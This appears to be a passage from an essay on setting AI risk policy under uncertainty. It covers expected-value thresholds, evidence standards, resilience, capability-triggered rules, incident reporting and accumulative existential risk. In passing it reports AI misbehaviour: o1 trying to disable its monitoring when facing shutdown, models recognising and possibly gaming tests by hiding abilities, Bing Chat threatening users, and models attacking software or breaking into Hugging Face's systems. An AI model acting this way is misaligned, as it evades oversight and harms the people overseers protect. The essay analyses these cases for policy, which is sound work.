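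In April 2025 the US National Science Foundation began cancelling grants that no longer matched the new administration's priorities, including grants for work on misinformation and diversity. Some of the cancelled projects studied how AI spreads falsehoods or treats people unequally, so research on present harms clearly lost public money. The foundation did not cite superintelligence as a reason.

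## When thin evidence is enough to act on

Governments have to divide money and time between dangers even when nobody knows how likely some of them are. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Roache relied on the same principle in her reply to Nordmann.

### "Big bang, low bar"

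Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The day before, Roger Boisjoly and four other engineers at the supplier Thiokol had argued for hours that freezing weather could make the seals in the booster rockets fail. Thiokol's managers at first recommended a delay but gave in when NASA officials protested. NASA's management had aimed for no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches. Engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman later questioned put the risk at about one in 100.

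Price concludes that people who want to dismiss a possible catastrophe, such as extinction from AI, need a stronger case than people who want to investigate it, because wrongly ignoring the danger would be the worse mistake. He thinks the editors of *Nature* overlooked this in their 2023 editorial. He suggests the record of commercial airlines, about one serious accident in ten million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the risk people should accept from AI.

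The case for early action was stronger for the shuttle than it is for AI. Boisjoly's team had worked on the part that failed, had data on how it behaved in the cold, and asked only for a postponement. A worldwide ban on training larger models would cost far more than a postponed launch, and the people who recommend it have never examined the machine they fear. Price acknowledges the difference in expertise, but his slogan is about which dangers to take seriously, not how much to spend on them.

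### When a measure is worth its cost

Expected value gives a simple rule for spending. Suppose a measure costs *C*, a catastrophe would cause a loss of *L*, and the measure lowers the probability of the catastrophe by *d*. The expected benefit is *d* × *L*, so the measure is worth taking if

*d* > *C* ÷ *L*.

Take a measure that costs $10 billion, and value each of the 8.2 billion people now alive at $1 million. Extinction would then be a loss of $8.2 quadrillion, and the measure breaks even at

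$10 billion ÷ $8.2 quadrillion ≈ 0.0000012, or about one in 820,000.

This gives no weight to future lives, which would make the threshold far lower.

The rule depends on how much the measure lowers the probability of extinction. People often confuse this with the probability itself. The $10 billion would achieve nothing if it left a 5 per cent chance of extinction unchanged, but it would pay for itself if it cut a one in 100,000 chance by about an eighth.

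The rule can also require enormous sacrifices. By the same arithmetic, a measure that cut the risk by one percentage point would be worth $82 trillion, most of what the world produces in a year. Many people who would accept the rule for $10 billion would reject it for $82 trillion, and they would need to explain where it stops applying.

### What the rule leaves open

A low standard of evidence would justify acting on many possible catastrophes at once. In the extreme case, which philosophers call "Pascal's mugging," a stranger asks for someone's wallet and promises in return to prevent a disaster. However unlikely he is to be telling the truth, he can always name a disaster large enough to make paying look worthwhile. Price answers that experts have to screen such claims, and that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

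That answer deals with the stranger, but not with other experts. Suppose pandemic specialists also have a $10 billion plan, which would lower the risk of extinction by one in 50,000, while the AI plan would lower it by one in 500,000. Both plans pass the test, but a government that can afford only one should choose the pandemic plan, because it lowers the risk ten times as much for the same money. "Big bang, low bar" is therefore an argument for looking at AI risk, and only a comparison with other dangers can show whether AI should come first.

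The rule also assumes that the measure helps. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor warn that some measures could backfire. They are mainly concerned about "nonproliferation", or limiting who can build or obtain powerful AI, for example through licences. If only a few companies may build such models, thousands of businesses will depend on the same ones, and an attacker who finds one weakness can use it against all those businesses.

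Suppose officials see a 60 per cent chance that a licensing law will lower the probability of catastrophe by one in 100,000, and a 40 per cent chance that the law will raise it by two in 100,000. The law would probably help, but it would be a bad bet because the expected change is an increase of (0.4 × 2) − (0.6 × 1) = 0.2 in 100,000, or one in 500,000.

The other difficulty is estimating the probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that insurers can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and poker players can calculate their odds from the rules of the game. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither a record of similar events nor an exact model, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Price replies that the *Challenger* engineers had no large trials either, and that doing nothing is also a choice, so people have to work with rough estimates.

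He is right that nobody can avoid choosing. But the rule has the same weakness as Roache's method. When two advisers' guesses fall on opposite sides of the break-even point, a minister can't use the rule to decide which adviser to believe.

### Attention, evidence and restrictions

Much of the disagreement comes from applying one standard of evidence to very different responses. In early 2025 astronomers calculated that an asteroid called YR4 had about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. That was ample reason to measure its path again with telescopes, but it would have been a poor reason to evacuate a country. Nobody launched a spacecraft to deflect it, and the new measurements soon ruled out the collision.

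Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if, as with YR4, more research might show that it was zero all along. They consider catastrophe from misaligned AI speculative because they expect companies to withdraw an unreliable system long before trusting it with important decisions. But Anthropic had already released Claude Mythos 5 when the UK AI Security Institute discovered in July 2026 that the model would attack real people's software.

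Evidence that is too weak to justify a measure can still justify a test. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a danger is real, and a $10 billion measure would prevent $50 billion of damage if it is and achieve nothing if it isn't. Taking the measure now has an expected value of 0.1 × $50 billion − $10 billion, a loss of $5 billion. Now suppose a test could first establish whether the danger is real. The government would take the measure only if it was, for an expected gain of 0.1 × ($50 billion − $10 billion) = $4 billion, so the test is worth up to $4 billion. Real tests are less conclusive and so worth less, but any test that could change the decision has some value.

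| Response | Example | Cost if the danger isn't real | Support it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | A committee hears from researchers | A few days' work | A coherent argument from people who know the subject |
| Gathering evidence | Companies report safety tests and accidents | Staff time and paperwork | A reason to think the results could change a decision |
| Restriction | A ban on releasing a model | Lost benefits and lost freedom | Evidence of the danger, and reason to think the ban would reduce it |

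Restrictions need the most support partly because they fall on people who may have done nothing wrong. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan suggest a higher standard of justification when a government acts on harms that haven't happened, burdens companies for what criminals might do with their products, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. Price's own reasoning supports some of this. He notes that criminal courts put the burden of proof on the prosecution because wrongful convictions do so much harm, and a mistaken ban can do serious harm too.

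The size of the possible loss still matters for restrictions. A 30-day delay before releasing a model is much easier to justify than a permanent ban. If the harm could be irreversible, waiting for certainty may make the restriction useless.

### The dispute over "evidence-based" policy

Almost everyone in the debate wants AI policy to follow the evidence, but they disagree about what to do while evidence is scarce. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California's bill on catastrophic risk, he said the state's approach must rest on empirical evidence. Martin Casado, an investor at Andreessen Horowitz, wanted to keep the existing rules until researchers understood AI's "marginal risk", the danger it adds beyond that of earlier computer systems. People also demand evidence before acting on present harms. Jacob Helberg, an adviser at a Stanford University centre, dismissed action on AI discrimination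 as "a solution in search of a problem" because he saw no massive evidence of such discrimination.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes all three men and argues that the existing evidence is skewed, partly because companies choose what to publish. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the causes. Some harms are also easier to measure than others. Researchers can easily check whether a model insults an ethnic group, but subtler prejudices in how it describes people are harder to find. A good safety record may also mean little when accidents are rare. The space shuttle *Challenger*, for example, flew successfully nine times before it exploded.

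Casper and colleagues recommend separating "substantive" rules, which cover what developers may do with AI, from "process" rules, which cover how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts concerns process. Thin evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to introduce process rules, because these produce the missing evidence. The paper lists 15 suitable measures, including a register of frontier models, outside risk assessments, and protection for employees who report violations. By its count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of them, while Britain and the United States had each fully adopted one, a government institute that studies AI.

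Their case has weaknesses. They describe the cost of unnecessary paperwork as practically negligible beside the large-scale risks of AI, but that compares a certain cost with an uncertain benefit, and nobody has shown how much a register would lower the risk. Every bias they list tends to hide harm, and they leave out biases that exaggerate it, such as the tendency of specialists in a danger to overestimate it. They mention that lawyers advise companies not to write about dangers in documents that a court could read, and hope that compulsory reports will solve this. But a law that makes companies file reports can't easily make their engineers write frankly in emails.

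Casper and colleagues also criticise *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article in which Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers asked for strong evidence before governments adopted "highly committal" policies. Casper's group found the article's proposed milestones too vague to be useful, and complained that it didn't disclose five contributors' ties to companies that regulation might affect. Bommasani and most of the same researchers disclosed such ties when they published more specific proposals in July 2025. They asked governments to encourage testing before release, make companies publish more about safety, monitor harm after release and protect independent researchers. These proposals closely resemble the list of 15. The two groups still differ in emphasis, but both now want rules that produce evidence.

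Bommasani was also a lead writer of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Newsom requested in the month of his veto. In it, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue that evidence includes simulations, tests and history as well as observed harm. Physicists can predict what a nuclear weapon would do to a city without setting one off. Oil companies' scientists forecast global warming quite accurately decades ago, while the companies publicly stressed the uncertainty. A British government review later estimated that ignoring climate change could cost at least 5 per cent of world output a year, and reducing emissions only about 1 per cent.

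These examples show that a forecast can be good enough to act on, but the forecasters knew the relevant physics. Nobody has a comparable theory of what a superintelligence would do. The early warnings also proved correct in the main historical cases, which are tobacco, fossil fuels and internet security. Kapoor and Narayanan describe a case in which the warning proved wrong. The US government restricted encryption software because it feared that criminals would use it to hide their messages, and even began a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. It later dropped most of the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Anyone using history to decide how early to act should count both kinds of case.

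The California study is more persuasive about how quickly evidence can change. It found that evidence that AI can help make biological weapons had grown in the three months between its draft and final version. OpenAI had said in April 2025 that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. A legislature that decides to wait for better evidence therefore needs a way to notice when it arrives.

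### AlgorithmWatch's alternative

AlgorithmWatch accepts that AI poses long-term risks but objects to ranking dangers by expected value. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, argue that surveys about unprecedented events collect personal judgements, which a formula then treats like the known odds of a coin toss. They also think the calculation looks neutral but favours one moral view, because it can count deaths more easily than losses of dignity or justice. If people have basic rights, a benefit to somebody else can't simply cancel out a violation.

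Their other objection is that forecasters neglect complicated routes to disaster. For example, human rights violations could weaken democracy, which could make countries worse at cooperating and leave them unable to deal with a threat to everyone's survival. Loi and colleagues consider this about as plausible a path to the collapse of civilisation as misaligned AI, though they acknowledge that the neglect of such paths needs more research. If they are right about its plausibility, Price's principle supports them, because the bar for evidence should be as low for a slow catastrophe as for a sudden one.

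AlgorithmWatch would instead set priorities based on people's rights, who holds power over whom, and documented effects in particular places. For example, it investigated what chatbots told people before regional elections in Germany and found that the safeguards against misinformation did not properly protect regional candidates. This kind of work gives regulators a specific problem to fix.

People committed to rights still have to compare dangers. An authority with ten inspectors may receive complaints about both biased hiring and illegal surveillance, and it will have to leave some people's rights unprotected. Loi and colleagues offer no rule for choosing. The $8.2 quadrillion figure counts only the living, so their objection that huge numbers of future people swamp every present concern doesn't apply to it. Extinction would violate every living person's right to life, so even someone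 who refuses to add up lives has a reason to prevent it.

### Resilience

Some measures make sense under several forecasts. *Radical Optionality* recommends preparing governments for a broad range of scenarios. It assumes a real possibility that, within ten years, AI will change society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. That is much easier to accept than a prediction of extinction, but it is still a forecast that a sceptic could reject.

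Narayanan and Kapoor recommend building resilience, the ability to absorb harm and recover from it, through measures that even the sceptic could support. Someone who learns from a chatbot how to make a dangerous virus still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Companies that sell synthetic DNA may stop him by checking their orders, wherever he got the instructions. Hospitals and schools could use AI to find weaknesses in their own computers before criminals do. These precautions would be useful even if AI never improved again, because pandemics and hackers already exist. Narayanan and Kapoor also want to protect the free press and fair labour markets, which would help people affected by present harms.

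*AI Is Not Normal Technology* suggests that *AI as Normal Technology* may be right about policy for the wrong reasons. It argues that AI need not resemble earlier technologies just because its effects arrive gradually at first. It too supports stronger defences, but does so because AI is so unusual. Support from people who disagree about the future is a good sign for a policy.

Resilience works only if someone is left who can recover. A hospital can restore its files from a backup, but people would have no backup if a superintelligence permanently took control. Some forms of resilience could make such a takeover more likely. Narayanan and Kapoor favour the open release of models because it spreads the means of defence widely, but they admit that it might make a superintelligence harder to control.

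Resilience is also hard to organise. In their 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that it requires legislators to provide money and many agencies to work together, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a company. A few weeks after they published it, the US government used export controls against Anthropic's newest models.

### Rules that take effect when a model gains a dangerous ability

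People can also prepare without agreeing on a forecast by deciding in advance what to do if a test finds a particular ability in a model. Someone who expects dangerous models next year and someone who doesn't expect them at all can agree on the same rule, because it requires little of them until the test result arrives. Such a rule also avoids the mistake Nordmann described, since people keep treating the ability as hypothetical until somebody has evidence of it.

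Anthropic has used this approach. It committed to stronger safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In May 2025 it applied them to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them. Google had set an early warning level for cyberattack capability, which Gemini 2.5 Pro reached.

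Laws on frontier AI have more often relied on the amount of computing used in training than on tests of a model's abilities. A developer can estimate that amount before training starts. Tests require a model, so a rule that depends on them may come too late to prevent an accident during training. But the amount of computing is a poor guide to danger, and developers keep finding ways to get the same performance with less of it.

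Bommasani and colleagues also describe thresholds based on how many people a system affects. The EU applies stricter rules to online platforms with at least 45 million monthly EU users. A legislature could similarly require an audit of any hiring program that has screened 100,000 applicants, which would protect people from a present harm without anyone having to predict what AI will do next.

The main objection to rules based on abilities is that they are only as good as the tests. In one experiment, OpenAI's model o1 tried to disable its monitoring in 5 per cent of cases when led to believe it would otherwise be shut down. Models can also often tell when somebody is testing them, and a model that hid an ability during the test would not trigger the rule. Companies have reasons to prefer a reassuring result, and they can change any rule they wrote themselves. Independent testers and a legal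 threshold would help with the companies' incentives, but they wouldn't stop a model from behaving differently when it recognises a test.

### Reporting accidents and near misses

A system for reporting incidents needs even less agreement about the future. Under such a system, developers must tell a public authority when their AI causes harm or nearly does, and the authority looks for patterns and warns others. Bommasani and colleagues recommend compulsory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users. They would begin with a short, precise list of harms, because authorities in other fields have asked for too much and struggled to find the important reports among the trivial ones. In American aviation, pilots and others are encouraged to be honest because they can report safety problems in confidence to NASA, which passes on what it learns.

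The system can still miss a great deal. Doctors and companies often fail to report bad reactions to vaccines even when the law requires it. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) describes gaps in the European rules and cites the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems. It warns that similar events could go unreported if regulators interpret the rules without regard to their purpose, and gives two further examples from 2026, including a breach of an Australian government health portal. Processing reports is also expensive. The US cybersecurity agency expects its compulsory system to cost billions of dollars over ten years, though it could save more by preventing attacks.

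There are also harms that no one can report. A woman rejected for a job by a program may never learn that a program was involved, so the authority might hear about every dramatic software failure and very little about discrimination. Regular audits would find more of these cases. The authority also can't learn from an accident that nobody survives. Near misses can help by revealing a weakness before it causes a disaster, but only if smaller versions of the disaster happen first.

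### Whether present harms could add up to a catastrophe

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh questions whether present harms and existential risk are separate subjects. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), she contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, with an "accumulative" one. In the accumulative kind, many smaller harms gradually weaken society until a shock it could once have survived makes it collapse for good. She compares this to climate change, in which each emission is minor but the total can do irreversible damage.

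She explains how this could happen using systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a system affect one another. A small disturbance spreads through connected systems. It can grow as it spreads, as when one failed power station overloads the next. It can also feed back on itself. For example, a government that increases surveillance may provoke resistance and then respond with more surveillance. Eventually the whole system may pass a threshold and change abruptly.

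Her illustration is set in 2040. Forged evidence and personalised propaganda have made public debate almost impossible, criminals can break into household devices, surveillance is nearly universal, and automation has eliminated almost 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Any one of these might be manageable, but together they leave economies and governments too fragile to withstand another shock.

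If Kasirzadeh is right, a law against manipulation or mass surveillance also reduces existential risk, and the two groups of campaigners have less reason to compete. Someone who cares only about extinction would then have to take an interest in labour markets and the press.

The argument is weakest on its threshold. Kasirzadeh leaves the threshold's value for other work to determine, so nobody can say how close a society is to it, or what observation would show that a society isn't approaching it. Societies can also recover, as Germany and Japan did after far worse destruction than deepfakes have caused, and a collapse is existential only if it is permanent. Narayanan and Kapoor share her concern about gradual harms and consider them extremely serious, but doubt that they would be existential.

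The accumulative argument could also be risky for people who campaign on present harms. If a city stops using a biased welfare program because bias might eventually help destroy civilisation, it has a reason to start using the program again when somebody shows that the connection is weak. A better argument against the program is that it wrongly cut off a family's benefits and they couldn't pay the rent.
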